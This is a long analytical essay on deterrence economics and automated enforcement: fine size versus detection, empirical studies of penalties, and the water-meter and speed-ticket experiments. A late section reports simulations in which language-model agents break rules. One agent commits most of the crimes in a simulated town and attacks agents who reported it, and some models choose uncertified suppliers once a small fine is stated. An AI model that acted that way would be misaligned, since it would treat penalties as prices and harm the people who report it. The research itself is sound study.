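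**Large sanctions can be expensive to impose.** *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) considers people who resist larger fines harder, for instance by hiding assets. Collection costs then rise with the fine, which lowers the best fine. People facing a larger fine may also work harder to avoid detection, which can raise or lower the best fine. Becker adds that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very heavy. Officials who hear appeals could resist an automated enforcer's penalties in the same way.

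Such costs restrain an enforcer only if it bears them itself. Stigler observed that enforcement agencies do not fully account for the costs they impose on the people they regulate, and thought that an agency should in principle reimburse the defence costs of people it charges who turn out to be innocent. If appealing is slow and expensive for claimants but cheap for the office, the office's budget will include very little of the cost of a wrongful ban.

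**Heavy penalties for small offences can encourage large ones.** In Stigler's example, a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. The penalty removes the incentive to stop at the smaller theft, which Stigler named marginal deterrence. Beccaria had made a similar argument two centuries earlier.

Suppose each of the 1,000 people can choose between a minor violation worth $100 and a grave one worth $150, and the enforcer can check only ten people. If both violations carry a $10,000 sanction, the expected sanction is $100 for either. The minor violation then has an expected profit of zero and the grave one $50, so everyone commits the grave one. If the enforcer cuts the sanction for the minor violation to $4,800, its expected profit rises to $52, and everyone switches to it.

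This is a large improvement, but an enforcer that counts violations would see none, because there are 1,000 of them before and after the change. It would discover marginal deterrence only if its score gave graver violations more weight, or if grave violations tended to bring extra ones with them. So a designer who wants graduated penalties from a compliance optimizer has to put gravity into the score. Even then the reduction has a price. As Polinsky and Shavell note, a sanction low enough to draw people away from the grave offence may be too low to deter the minor one. (In American prison data, Crino, Immordino and Piccolo (2017), in *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, did find that steeper penalty schedules go with less severe crimes.)

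An optimizer could also discover one form of leniency, a lower fine for people who report themselves. Polinsky and Shavell describe a $1,000 fine with a 10 percent chance of detection, for an expected fine of $100. If the state charges $99 to people who report themselves, violators will come forward, deterrence will hardly change, and the state will save the cost of finding them. But this works only if the optimizer's score counts actual violations rather than recorded ones, since each confession adds to the record and would make the enforcer look worse.

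### Corrections that depend on caring about the punished

Risk aversion makes rare, heavy sanctions more attractive to an enforcer that optimizes only for compliance, even though it is economists' best-known reason for avoiding the maximum fine. A risk-averse person dislikes a small chance of a large loss more than a certain loss of the same average size. Economists often model this by assuming that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth. On that assumption, someone with $20,000 would give up a $100 gain to avoid a 0.73 percent chance of losing $10,000, whereas a risk-neutral person would need a 1 percent chance. The enforcer could therefore get the same compliance with about a quarter fewer checks.

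If the enforcer also considers the welfare of the people it punishes, it must count the fear that makes heavy sanctions effective as a harm. Polinsky and Shavell show that the best fine is then generally below the maximum, because a somewhat smaller fine with more frequent checks reduces a risk that violators greatly dislike.

This concern applies both to acts that are sometimes worth committing and to acts that nobody should commit, as Kaplow (1989) showed in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*. In one of his examples, everyone starts with wealth of 12 and each act does harm of 1. Nine people in ten would gain 0.1 from the act, and the tenth would gain 1. Detecting enough acts to deter everyone would cost more than it is worth, so the best policy deters only the people who would gain 0.1. The best fine is 9.84, below the maximum of about 11.9, because the people who still commit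 the act bear the risk of paying it.

When Kaplow made detection cheaper in another example, deterring everyone became worthwhile, and the maximum fine was best again. If nobody offends, nobody pays the fine, so even an enforcer that cares about offenders has no reason to threaten a smaller one. This exception is dangerous for automated enforcement because it holds only if the enforcer makes no false findings and nobody breaks the rule by accident. A benefits office with faulty data matches and forgetful claimants meets neither condition. If its system wrongly predicted full compliance, it could give full weight to claimants' suffering and still threaten the longest ban.

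False findings alone do not lower the best fine in these models. Polinsky and Shavell find that it stays at the maximum when people are risk neutral, because a larger fine need not raise an innocent person's expected loss, which was $2 under both policies in the worked example. The best fine is lower when people are risk averse and their welfare counts. It can be much lower, since law-abiding people often far outnumber offenders and all of them bear some risk of a mistaken sanction.

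Becker mentions another possible drawback: society may dislike treating offenders very differently depending on whether they are caught. If people did violate the rule under the policy of rare checks, one violator in a hundred would lose $10,000 and the other 99 would lose nothing. A compliance score does not measure that inequality, because it depends on how many people violate the rule, not on how the punishment is distributed among them.

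### The fine of harm divided by certainty

When the probability of detection is fixed, the standard model gives a much more moderate fine, which Miceli writes as *h*/*p*, the harm divided by that probability. Polinsky and Shavell trace the formula to Bentham.

This answer is consistent with Becker's. If the authority can also choose *p*, it will save money by lowering *p*, and as *p* falls, the fine that matches the harm rises until it reaches the limit. Polinsky and Shavell add that the authority should lower *p* slightly further and accept some extra violations, because the saving on detection outweighs the small net damage those violations do. The formula therefore prevents extreme fines only when the authority cannot cut detection.

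Detection that covers several offences at once can keep the fine for a minor violation below the maximum. A police officer beside a road may notice littering as well as speeding, and a tax audit can turn up many kinds of error. Suppose everyone owns $10,000, and a single 10 percent detection rate covers two violations, one doing $200 of harm and the other $3,000. Dividing harm by the detection rate gives fines of $2,000 and $30,000, but the state has to cap the larger fine at $10,000. Cutting detection would save money but weaken deterrence of the larger violation, because its fine cannot go any higher. The detection rate therefore stays up, and the fine for the smaller violation can stay moderate.

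Automated monitoring often works like this, since one scan of a file can check many rules. But a pure compliance optimizer would have no reason to choose $2,000 over $10,000 for the smaller violation. The argument for the lower fine is that a higher one would deter people whose gain exceeds the harm they do, but deterring them raises a compliance score.

The formula must also account for the cost of imposing the fine. If a polluter does $10,000 of harm, the state catches half of all polluters, and fining one costs $3,000, Polinsky and Shavell's best fine is $23,000, which is twice the harm plus the cost of imposing it. A fixed cost per case makes the best fine larger because each violation also causes that expense. Collection costs that grow with the size of the fine make the best fine smaller.

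When detection becomes cheaper, the state can catch more violators, so a smaller penalty fits the harm. If a violation does $200 of harm, the fine falls from $2,000 when the state catches 10 percent of violators to $250 when it catches 80 percent. In Becker's fuller model, where the authority chooses both *p* and *s*, better police technology also lowers the best punishment. Becker suggested that this might explain why punishments had become milder as policing improved.

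Suppose the cost of a check in the worked example drops from $10 to 10 cents. Checking rarely then saves $49 instead of $4,900. If checks were free, the enforcer could check everyone, and a $100 sanction would be enough if there were no false findings. An optimizer would then no longer have a reason to prefer the $10,000 sanction, but it would have no reason to prefer the $100 one either.

### Recent models of auditing and monitoring

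Computer scientists and economists have recently extended this reasoning to enforcers that use algorithms to decide whom to check. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models an agency that pays people according to what they report about themselves. The agency announces how often it will audit each kind of report. Each audit costs money and always exposes any false report, and the penalty is at least as large as the payment. The agency cautiously assumes that applicants will settle on the pattern of reporting that is worst for it, among those in which no applicant could do better by changing their own report.

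They prove that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit can never lower either the best result the agency can guarantee itself or social welfare. The proof for penalties is essentially Becker's. If the penalty doubles, the agency can halve its audits, leave everyone's incentives unchanged and keep the savings. In their simulations, audit rates fell as penalties rose.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Applicants always know their true circumstances, so every false report is deliberate, and honest people never pay a penalty. Penalties also cancel out in social welfare, because the agency receives whatever the applicant loses. Das and colleagues leave imperfect audits for future work. Polinsky and Shavell's earlier result suggests that mistakes alone would not overturn the theorem, provided that people are risk neutral. Risk aversion and applicants who misread the form are more serious threats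 to the welfare half of the theorem. Some of those applicants would misreport whatever the penalty, and one heavy penalty may do far more damage to a poor family than several light ones that add up to the same amount.

In their simulations, the choice of objective also affected strictness. With the penalty held fixed, the policy that was best for the agency generally audited more and left less misreporting than the policy that was best for welfare, which saved money on audits and allowed some false reports.

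Violators in Das and colleagues' model cannot invent new ways to break the rules, but the firm in Jin, Sokol and Wagman's *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (2026) can. After the regulator detects and sanctions a harmful practice, the firm can pay to redesign it, and the regulator then has to detect the new version. With a limit on sanctions, the game can settle in three ways: the firm complies fully, it does harm until the regulator recognizes the practice and then stops, or it keeps redesigning the practice.

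AI monitoring can lead the firm to stop once it is recognized instead of constantly redesigning, but only if the regulator invests beyond a certain threshold. That threshold rises if the firm also uses AI to make redesign cheaper. Below the threshold, more monitoring can overload the regulator with cases without deterring the firm or reducing harm. The overload is worse when people have to review what the AI flags and there are too few reviewers. The rate of false alarms then matters as much as the amount of detection.

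A regulator below the threshold would see detections rise while harm stayed level, which could lead it to keep raising sanctions. Higher penalties might help if the law allowed them, but the regulator's records would look much the same whether it needed heavier penalties, more monitoring or more reviewers.

Better prediction does not guarantee more deterrence either. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) begins with New York City's inspections of illegally divided homes. When inspectors followed up the worst-sounding complaints, they found conditions bad enough to order people out in 13 percent of cases. After the city began using data to predict which buildings were dangerous, the figure rose above 70 percent. This large gain in accuracy does not show whether fewer landlords broke the rules.

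In their model, the environment switches between high and low risk, and opportunities for violations arise only when risk is high. The enforcer can learn about the risk only by monitoring. A short-sighted enforcer stops monitoring when its data suggest that risk is low, so it misses the switch back to high risk. In the long run, it does no better than an enforcer that ignores its data entirely. An enforcer that values information keeps some monitoring going even when risk looks low. Potential violators expect this and break the rules less often.

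The enforcer in this model chooses only how closely to monitor, so the improvement comes entirely from certainty. An enforcer that could also set the sanction might make up for gaps in its monitoring with heavier penalties, as Becker's reasoning would suggest, and never learn that steadier monitoring would have worked. Che and colleagues also find that the benefit of steadier monitoring disappears when potential violators can see the same detection data as the enforcer, because they can then adjust their behaviour to its monitoring at every moment.

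## Whether harsher penalties raise compliance

In Becker's model, doubling the penalty deters a risk-neutral person as much as doubling the chance of catching them. Researchers have tested this on real offenders for decades. Their results are relevant to premise 2, that more severity never lowers the compliance score, and to the stronger condition that more severity keeps raising the score up to the cap.

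Nagin, who has reviewed this research several times, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment. This is narrower than the common claim that certainty of punishment deters, because nearly all the evidence concerns the chance of being caught, not of being prosecuted, convicted or sentenced. Nagin therefore warns that the evidence does not support laws that make prison mandatory after an arrest.

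An automated enforcer could make punishment more certain without making violators more likely to be caught. If the benefits office checks more files, it catches more of the claimants who hide income. If it checks the same number but stops letting caseworkers waive the ban, violators are also more likely to be punished. Nagin's evidence gives no reason to expect this second change to reduce violations.

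### Natural experiments with heavier penalties

Comparing places with long and short prison sentences is a poor test, because places with more crime may respond by lengthening sentences. Better studies compare similar people who face different penalties more or less by chance.

Under California's three-strikes law, people with two convictions for certain serious or violent felonies face 25 years or more in prison for a third. The economists Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two such strikes with people who had stood trial for two but been convicted in one case of a lesser offence that did not count. The groups were similar in age, race and time spent in prison. Nagin reports that arrest rates were about 20 percent lower among those with two strikes. That is a modest reduction for so severe a threat, and Helland and Tabarrok estimated that the extra imprisonment cost far more than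 the avoided crime was worth. A reanalysis also found that the reduction was almost entirely in drug arrests and that initial differences between the groups could explain it.

Italy provides better evidence that severity matters. In July 2006 its parliament took three years off the sentences of people already in prison, and almost 22,000 were released on August 1. Anyone who reoffended within five years would have to serve the cancelled time, which ranged from one to 36 months, on top of the new sentence. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face very different threats, depending only on when they had entered prison. *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, 2009) followed 25,814 former prisoners until the end of February 2007. Each extra month of threatened prison reduced the probability of reoffending by 0.16 percentage points, or 1.3 percent.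 The paper estimates that a 50 percent increase in the expected sentence would cut reoffending by about 35 percent over seven months.

That effect is substantial, but it does not measure severity alone, because each extra month of threatened prison was also a month less served. Nagin and two colleagues concluded in a separate review that imprisonment, compared with sanctions such as probation, either has no effect on later offending or slightly increases it. If so, part of the Italian result may come from the shorter stay. But Drago and colleagues cite evidence from Georgia that longer stays reduce reoffending. If they do, the Italian figure understates deterrence. The threat was also unusually concrete, since each person could know exactly how many extra months they faced. People with relatively long original sentences did not seem to be deterred at all.

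Another test is whether young people offend less once they face adult penalties. In Florida, they move from juvenile to adult courts at 18, and both their chance of prison and their likely sentence rise sharply. Lee and McCrary looked for an abrupt drop in offending at that age and, according to Nagin, found only a very small one that was far from statistically significant. The young men may not have noticed the change, so Hjalmarsson used a national survey to check. When young men became adults under criminal law, they raised their estimate of the risk of jail for stealing a car by 5.2 percentage points on average, but there was no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing. Because that increase is fairly small, this is weaker evidence against a deterrent effect of severity than it first appears.

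By contrast, an earlier paper by Levitt, based on state totals, found that juveniles respond to expected punishment at least as much as adults do. Lee and McCrary's results suggest that such totals mostly reflect incapacitation, meaning crimes prevented because people are locked up. Kessler and Levitt tried to exclude incapacitation by studying California just after it lengthened sentences for repeat offenders, who would have gone to prison anyway. In Drago and colleagues' summary, some crime rates fell by 4 percent after this change, which added, for example, five years to the sentence for a serious felony. But in Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors moved gun cases involving people with felony records into federal courts, where sentences were much longer, and Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent deterrent effect.

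Nagin interprets the evidence as showing that going from no penalty to a short sentence prevents a good deal of crime, while lengthening an already long sentence prevents little, possibly none. The invented benefits office follows the same pattern, since nearly all the improvement in compliance comes from replacing the warning with a fine.

A curve that only flattens is consistent with premise 2, but some evidence suggests that severity can do damage. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *Lethal effects of three strikes*, studied the 24 states that passed three-strikes laws between 1993 and 1995. The laws were associated with 10 to 12 percent more homicides in the short run and 23 to 29 percent more in the long run, with little sign of a compensating fall in other crime. They attribute the increase to a few criminals who feared the enhanced penalty and killed victims and witnesses to avoid resistance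 and identification, which would be a failure of marginal deterrence. The long-run figure is surprisingly large for the behaviour of "a few criminals", and a comparison of state trends cannot exclude the effects of other changes in the same years. It is therefore more believable that the laws increased homicides than that they did so by this much.

### Police presence

The evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime comes mainly from sudden changes in the number of police. In September 1944 the German occupiers arrested Denmark's entire police force. Street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on visible policing, changed less. In Washington, D.C., Klick and Tabarrok studied the terror alerts of 2002 and 2003, which were unrelated to ordinary crime. The alert level rose four times, police presence around the National Mall reportedly grew by about half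 each time, and crime there fell.

Randomized trials support this. In Minneapolis, where 3 percent of addresses and intersections accounted for half of all calls to the police, Sherman and Weisburd doubled patrols at some of these hot spots and not at others. Calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent. Nagin also describes a review of nine evaluations of hot-spot policing. Seven found significant reductions in crime, with no material displacement to neighbouring streets.

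An officer standing where a crime might happen seems to deter it. Nagin calls this the sentinel role and thinks it accounts for most of the deterrence that police provide. Evidence that catching people afterwards deters others is limited. Faster responses to emergency calls, for instance, did not lead to more arrests, perhaps because most people call well after the offender has left.

This makes the certainty finding hard to apply to software. An enforcer that scans files months after claimants submit them greatly increases the chance of catching a violation, but the claimants may never know. A closer equivalent to the officer on the corner would be a notice on the form that the office already has the employer's payroll data. The policing studies can't show whether such notices deter as well as patrols do.

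The certainty of being caught may also deter people partly through social consequences that automated enforcement lacks. A person who is arrested can lose the respect of family and friends, and perhaps a job, even if the court is lenient. Nagin suggests that these informal consequences can far outweigh the formal ones and depend more on being caught than on the sentence. A claimant who receives an automated letter, or a user whose post disappears, may suffer no such embarrassment, in which case the formal sanction would have to provide more of the deterrence.

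### Swift, certain and modest sanctions

Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE) applied the certainty principle to people on probation. Anyone who missed or failed a drug test received a quick, predictable sanction, such as a night in jail, instead of an occasional severe one.

Hawken and Kleiman's 2009 evaluation assigned 330 probationers to HOPE and 163 to ordinary supervision. Over the next year, the HOPE group failed 13 percent of its drug tests, against 46 percent in the comparison group, and missed 9 percent of its appointments, against 23 percent. Courts revoked probation for 7 percent of the HOPE group and 15 percent of the comparison group. HOPE participants also spent about half as many days behind bars, 138 against 267. The milder regime had apparently increased compliance while reducing punishment.

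Over a follow-up of more than six years, the differences were smaller. Forty-two percent of the HOPE group had several arrests for new crimes, against 47 percent of the comparison group, and 21 percent had returned to prison, against 29 percent.

Later trials did not reproduce the dramatic first-year results. Lattimore and colleagues ran randomized trials with 1,496 probationers in four counties, one each in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Probationers under HOPE averaged 0.70 new arrests, against 0.83 under ordinary probation, and convictions were nearly identical, at 0.38 and 0.37. A separate trial in Delaware, with 384 probationers, found no clear effect on arrests or reincarceration, while revocations rose from 21 to 30 percent.

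The replications are evidence against the idea that swift, reliable and mild responses work everywhere. They don't show that harsher sanctions work better, because no group in these trials received sanctions that were both certain and heavy. The Delaware result points to a particular risk in automated enforcement. A system that responds to every infraction gives people many more chances to accumulate a record, which can then justify the severe sanction the system was supposed to replace.

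### Whether certainty needs severity behind it

Some researchers think studies have not assessed the effect of severity fairly. Mendes and McDonald point out in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package* that deterrence theory multiplies the chance of arrest, the chance of conviction and the length of the sentence. If the police arrest 40 percent of offenders, courts convict half of those arrested and the average sentence is ten years, the expected sentence for a crime is 0.4 × 0.5 × 10, or two years. If any factor is zero, the expected sentence is zero. Many statistical studies nevertheless add the factors together, as if a sentence could deter people independently of the chance of receiving it.

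They reviewed 39 analyses in 33 published studies. Almost none of the analyses that added the factors found an effect of severity, but 15 of the 24 that multiplied them did. They then reanalysed data on robbery, burglary and larceny in some 30 American states in 1970, in which an earlier study had found no effect of sentence length. When they multiplied the factors, the expected time in prison was 1.82 months for a robbery, about six days for a burglary and three days for a larceny. Longer expected time went with lower crime rates for all three offences.

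This second result is weaker than it looks because expected cost combines certainty with severity, so it could predict crime even if offenders ignored sentence length. A better test in the same paper still multiplies the two factors but gives each its own weight. In that test, longer sentences went with less robbery and burglary but not less larceny. All of these results rely on comparisons between states, which have deeper problems.

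In *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, Durlauf and Nagin (2009) describe two problems with the early studies. Crime and punishment influence each other, so a correlation doesn't show which caused the other. Errors in counting crimes can also create the appearance of deterrence. Suppose a state has 1,000 crimes and sends 100 people to prison, but its police record only 800 of the crimes. Its crime rate looks lower than it is, and its certainty of imprisonment looks higher, at 12.5 percent instead of 10. Across many states, such errors make certainty appear to reduce crime even if it has no effect. The early studies may therefore have overstated the effect of certainty. This supports the dissenters' case, but it doesn't establish that severity works.

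Nagin concedes that certainty needs some consequence behind it. His example is an experiment by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski with 198 New Jersey probationers who were behind on court-ordered payments but apparently able to pay. Within six months, 13 percent of those under ordinary supervision had paid in full, compared with 39 percent of those who received a formal notice with a threat of jail. The researchers called this effect "the miracle of the cells". Adding community service or job training to the threat made no difference. Nagin concludes that the consequence must be severe enough to matter but need not be draconian.

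The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Mendes and McDonald are right that detection would be pointless if the penalty were zero, but nobody in the dispute proposes that. The question for premise 2 is whether a heavy penalty works better than a moderate one, and the natural experiments are more informative about that than the state comparisons. The payment experiment is also the closest of these studies to the benefits office, because it concerns an administrative duty rather than a crime. It supports a credible threat of something unpleasant but gives no evidence for imposing six months of it.

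### What an optimizer would do with this evidence

An enforcer with an accurate model of human behaviour would spend its money on detection first. Suppose that 100 claimants hide income from a benefits office each month. Doubling the office's checks would cost $50,000 and reduce the number to 80. Doubling the ban for those caught, from six months to twelve, would reduce it only to 99.

But the longer ban costs almost nothing, so a pure compliance optimizer would impose it as well. Durlauf and Nagin can recommend shifting money from prisons to police because long sentences use up funds that could pay for officers. The finding that severity is a weak deterrent therefore changes how the enforcer spends its money, but doesn't give it a reason to refuse extra severity that is nearly free. It would have a reason to refuse only if the extra severity had no effect on compliance or reduced it.

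Even if longer bans have no effect on compliance, an enforcer that has to estimate the effect may still choose them. Monthly counts are noisy, so the estimated effect will be slightly favourable about half the time. An enforcer that acts on its best estimate, however uncertain, will therefore choose the longer ban about half the time.

Severity becomes more attractive when the enforcer cannot make detection more certain. Privacy law may keep it from seeing payroll data, or its contract may fix the number of checks. Harsher penalties are then its only remaining way to raise compliance, and it will use them even for a small gain. Restricting an enforcer's surveillance without also capping its penalties may therefore unintentionally lead to harsher treatment.

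Learning from ordinary records can also distort the choice between checks and penalties. Suppose 100 claimants hide income and the office catches 10 percent of them, recording ten violations. After it doubles its checks, only 80 claimants hide income, but it catches 20 percent of them and records 16. A system that learns from recorded violations would wrongly estimate that more checks increase cheating, and it would favor penalties instead.

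Harsher penalties can also look more effective than they are because of when offices introduce them. Offices tend to toughen sanctions after a bad month, and the next month is usually closer to average whatever they do. A real improvement may also be temporary. In a 1982 survey of drink-driving laws in nine countries, Ross found that well-publicized new laws and police campaigns reduced traffic deaths, but that the effect mostly faded within a year, perhaps because drivers discovered that the risk of being caught was still low. An enforcer that measured results after three months would conclude that the measures had worked, and could keep raising sanctions as violations returned.

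Some biases can make severe penalties look less effective than they are. If the office saves its longest bans for the districts with the most violations, a naive comparison will make bans look useless or even look like a cause of violations. Assigning sanctions at random would give the enforcer clean evidence, but people who did the same thing would then receive different penalties, which is hard to justify to whoever gets the ban.

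### When the violators are AI agents

Rules may increasingly be broken by programs acting for people or companies, and these programs may not respond to penalties as people do. A language model cannot be imprisoned, and it may have no memory of its last sanction.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, November 30, 2026) tested sanctions in a simulated town of ten agents, all running on one of xAI's Grok models. The agents could talk, work and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal or commit arson. In one condition, reported crimes were proved as often as police in New South Wales clear that kind of crime, such as 30 percent of the time for a punch. In the other, every action left a signed entry in a shared record, so a true report always succeeded. A proven report brought an immediate sanction.

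At first agents could report crimes only at the police station, and few made the trip. Once they could report from anywhere, they reported about a third of crimes. With the signed record, 92 percent of reports were proven, compared with 42 percent without it. Total crimes over five runs were 118 with the record and 154 without it.

One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed 86 percent of the crimes. Sanctioned agents typically committed their next crime one simulated hour later. Anchor's profile instructed it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning Anchor treated being reported as more conflict, not as something to avoid. Anchor and other offenders also attacked agents who had reported them. The other nine agents behaved more as deterrence theory predicts, committing 11 crimes when proof was certain and 28 when it was not.

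This result doesn't show that penalties fail to work on AI agents, because the test involved one model and essentially one offender, whose instructions rewarded the behaviour that the sanctions were meant to stop. The sanctions were also too weak to outweigh the gains. By the study's rough calculation, an act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence, while a proven report lost the offender 210. With a third of crimes reported, the expected loss was about 69 points if proof was certain and 34 otherwise, so an agent weighing gains against losses would also have carried on. Even with certain proof, the sanction would have had to exceed about 240 points for intimidation to lose influence on average, and the study never tried a heavier one.

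The improvement among the other agents is also hard to interpret, because their prompts included a true statement about whether proof was certain. Either that statement or the record may have changed their behaviour. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also designed the record system that the study favours. They disclose this, registered their hypotheses in advance and published all the runs.

They also cite simulations with different results. In one, *Law in Silico*, language models that perceived punishments as more severe committed fewer simulated crimes in single decisions. In another, costly punishment helped a population of agents built on one model keep cooperating. Liu and colleagues' loophole experiment had an intermediate result, since heavier penalties delayed the model more than they stopped it.

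A small penalty can make people comply less than no penalty would. In a study by Gneezy and Rustichini, daycare centres introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased, apparently because parents began to treat the fine as a price. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) looked for the same effect in twelve language models. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges, a purchase covered by an environmental regulation. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner.

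In some trials the prompt gave only the regulation. In others it added that audits were unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, equal to the price difference. The regulation was worded either as a command to use certified suppliers or as a neutral statement that a regulation existed. The table shows the percentage of compliant choices for five of the models.

| Model | Command, no fine stated | Command, small fine | Neutral statement, no fine stated | Neutral statement, small fine |
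|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 71 | 20 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 40 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 100 | 81 | 50 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 8 |

Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little, but many of these differences are not small. Some models did not react this way. GPT-OSS and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time under the command, with or without the small fine.

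For Gemini, compliance under the command returned to 100 percent when the prompt described a likely audit and a fine of $7,200. Premise 2 fails here for small penalties, because stating one lowered compliance. But this gives little reassurance about harshness, since an optimizer that tried all the options on Gemini would avoid the small fine and choose either no stated fine or a large one. Under the command, those two options would produce equal compliance.

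The experiment doesn't isolate severity, however. The prompts changed both the size of the fine and the likelihood of an audit, so the models may have been responding to the latter. Another result suggests this. When Okamoto and colleagues told the agents that a similar company had been fined, compliance under weak enforcement rose from 8 to 92 percent for Grok and from 12 to 80 percent for Gemini. Enforcement had become more visible, although the fine was no larger.

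Enforcers can sometimes make a violation impossible for software agents, which police can rarely do for people. In other runs of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town, the system blocked every criminal action before it took effect, and no crimes occurred, although Anchor kept trying. This works only for acts that a program can recognize in advance, such as a punch in a simulated town. A misleading message would be harder to block. Sanctions may still be needed for such acts, and they could fall on the company that wrote the agent's instructions, because it has money to lose and can rewrite them.

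## Enforcers built to apply rules strictly

A rule-following enforcer imposes the penalty the rule sets, so it has no reason to seek the harshest one. It can still sanction people far too heavily, because lawmakers usually write rules for human enforcers, who miss most violations and forgive some of the rest.

### Penalties written for rare detection

Suppose a violation does $10 of harm and inspectors catch 1 percent of violators. In the standard economic model, the optimal fine is the harm divided by the probability of detection, or $1,000. The agency then installs software that catches 90 percent of violators. The same formula now gives a fine of about $11, but the fine set by the regulation is still $1,000.

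| | Inspectors | Software, old fine | Software, adjusted fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | 1% | 90% | 90% |
| Fine | $1,000 | $1,000 | $11.11 |
| Expected penalty | $10 | $900 | $10 |

With the old fine, a violator can expect to pay 90 times the harm. An auditor who checked the decisions one by one would find nothing wrong, since each fine is exactly what the regulation prescribes.

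Most people who broke the rule on purpose will stop, because few of them gain $900 from it. People who forget or misread a form can't decide to stop. Suppose 100 people a year break the rule by accident and do $1,000 of harm in total. The inspectors caught one of them, who paid $1,000. The software catches 90, who pay $90,000 in total. With the adjusted fine, those 90 would pay $1,000 in total, the same as the harm. The agency's statistics still look excellent, because the number of violations has fallen.

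Legislators rarely do this division, so real penalties may not fit the pattern. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that lawmakers probably assumed that enforcement would be expensive and that officials would show leniency. That is plausible for many rules but not for all. In Polinsky and Shavell's tax example, the usual penalty was only 20 percent of the underpayment, although the authorities audited very few returns. If they caught 90 percent of underpayments, someone who underpaid by a dollar would expect to pay back $1.08, which is not excessive. Better detection makes a penalty excessive where lawmakers had raised it to make up for violators who escape, or where nobody worried about its size because it rarely applied.

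### Water meters in Fresno

A field experiment in Fresno, California, varied both detection and the size of the fine. The city restricts summer lawn watering to three nights a week and used to rely on five part-time inspectors. *Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) reports that 68 percent of households broke the restrictions at least once in the summer of 2016, but the city sanctioned only 0.4 percent of violations.

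From July to September 2018, the city randomly assigned nearly 100,000 households either to the inspectors or to automated enforcement through their water meters. The standard fine was nothing for the first month with a violation, $50 for the second and $100 for the third, but the city set fines for some households at half or a quarter of those amounts.

The city fined 0.1 percent of households monitored by inspectors and 14.3 percent of those monitored by meters. Automated enforcement reduced violations by 17 percent and water use by about 3 percent. Cutting the fines made little difference to either. A household that faced $12.50 for its second month of violations complied about as well as one that faced $50, which suggests that the city could have lowered its penalties with little loss of compliance once it had the meters. But the experiment lasted only three months and the fines appeared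 on the following month's water bill, so some households may not have noticed how large they were.

The meters and the inspectors enforced slightly different rules. A meter can't distinguish a lawn sprinkler from a shower, so the city treated any use above 300 gallons an hour during banned hours as watering. A household with a burst pipe could therefore break the metered rule without watering anything.

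The number of residents who called to complain or dispute a sanction rose by 1,102 percent, and the city suspended fines the day after the pilot ended. In April 2019 the council cut the maximum penalty from $200 to $100, allowed more watering hours, raised the threshold to 400 gallons and barred fines based on meter readings. Under political pressure, the council had corrected the severity of the penalties but also given up the more reliable method of detection. Such pressure may not protect other groups as well. Browne and colleagues found that wealthier households and heavy water users made a disproportionate share of the extra calls, and benefit claimants are unlikely to have as much influence over a city council.

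### Turning a speed limit into code

A speed limit seems easy to automate, since a car is either above it or not. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes how Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested this by giving 52 computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, two weeks to each write a program that issued speeding tickets. All the students used the same data, which came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius on a commute of about an hour. One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent, while a third worked from a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked.

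For this single drive, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*. Programs written by students told to follow the letter of the law were especially likely to issue far more tickets than a police officer would, Ars Technica reported in *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Hartzog and colleagues later wrote that a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in a one-hour trip, on a route that had at most two police cars on a given day and often none.

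Much depended on what counted as one offence. An officer with a speed gun gets a single reading, but the car's computer produced a continuous stream of them. The programmers had to decide whether each reading above the limit was a separate offence or a run of them was a single offence. Suppose the computer takes a reading every second, the fine is $100 and a driver spends ten minutes slightly above the limit. The driver owes $60,000 if each reading is an offence and $100 if the whole run is one. Both programs apply the written fine, and the legislature never chose between them. The EU's Court of Justice faced the same choice when it decided to treat a lorry driver's missing record sheets as one infringement.

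The other big choice was how much speeding to tolerate. Most officers ignore the first 5 or 10 miles per hour over the limit. Without some margin, even a careful driver would have received tickets in the experiment, because the car went over the limit on hills even with cruise control set exactly to it. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own programs, nearly all said no, and one said yes provided she could add a secret exception for herself.

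The experiment used one drive, student programmers and tickets that nobody had to pay, so it is weak evidence about what a city would install. The red-light cameras that cities use often allow a grace period of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds. The experiment is better evidence that an instruction to apply a rule strictly leaves many decisions to whoever writes the code.

Those decisions then apply to everyone at once. Morse (2019), in *Government-to-Robot Enforcement*, gives the example of timekeeping software that doesn't count breaks employees work through. The mistake might cost a minimum-wage worker $1,000 a year, and if it affected 10 million workers, they would lose $10 billion. Police officers also misread rules, but they don't all make the same mistake at the same time.

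### What discretion does

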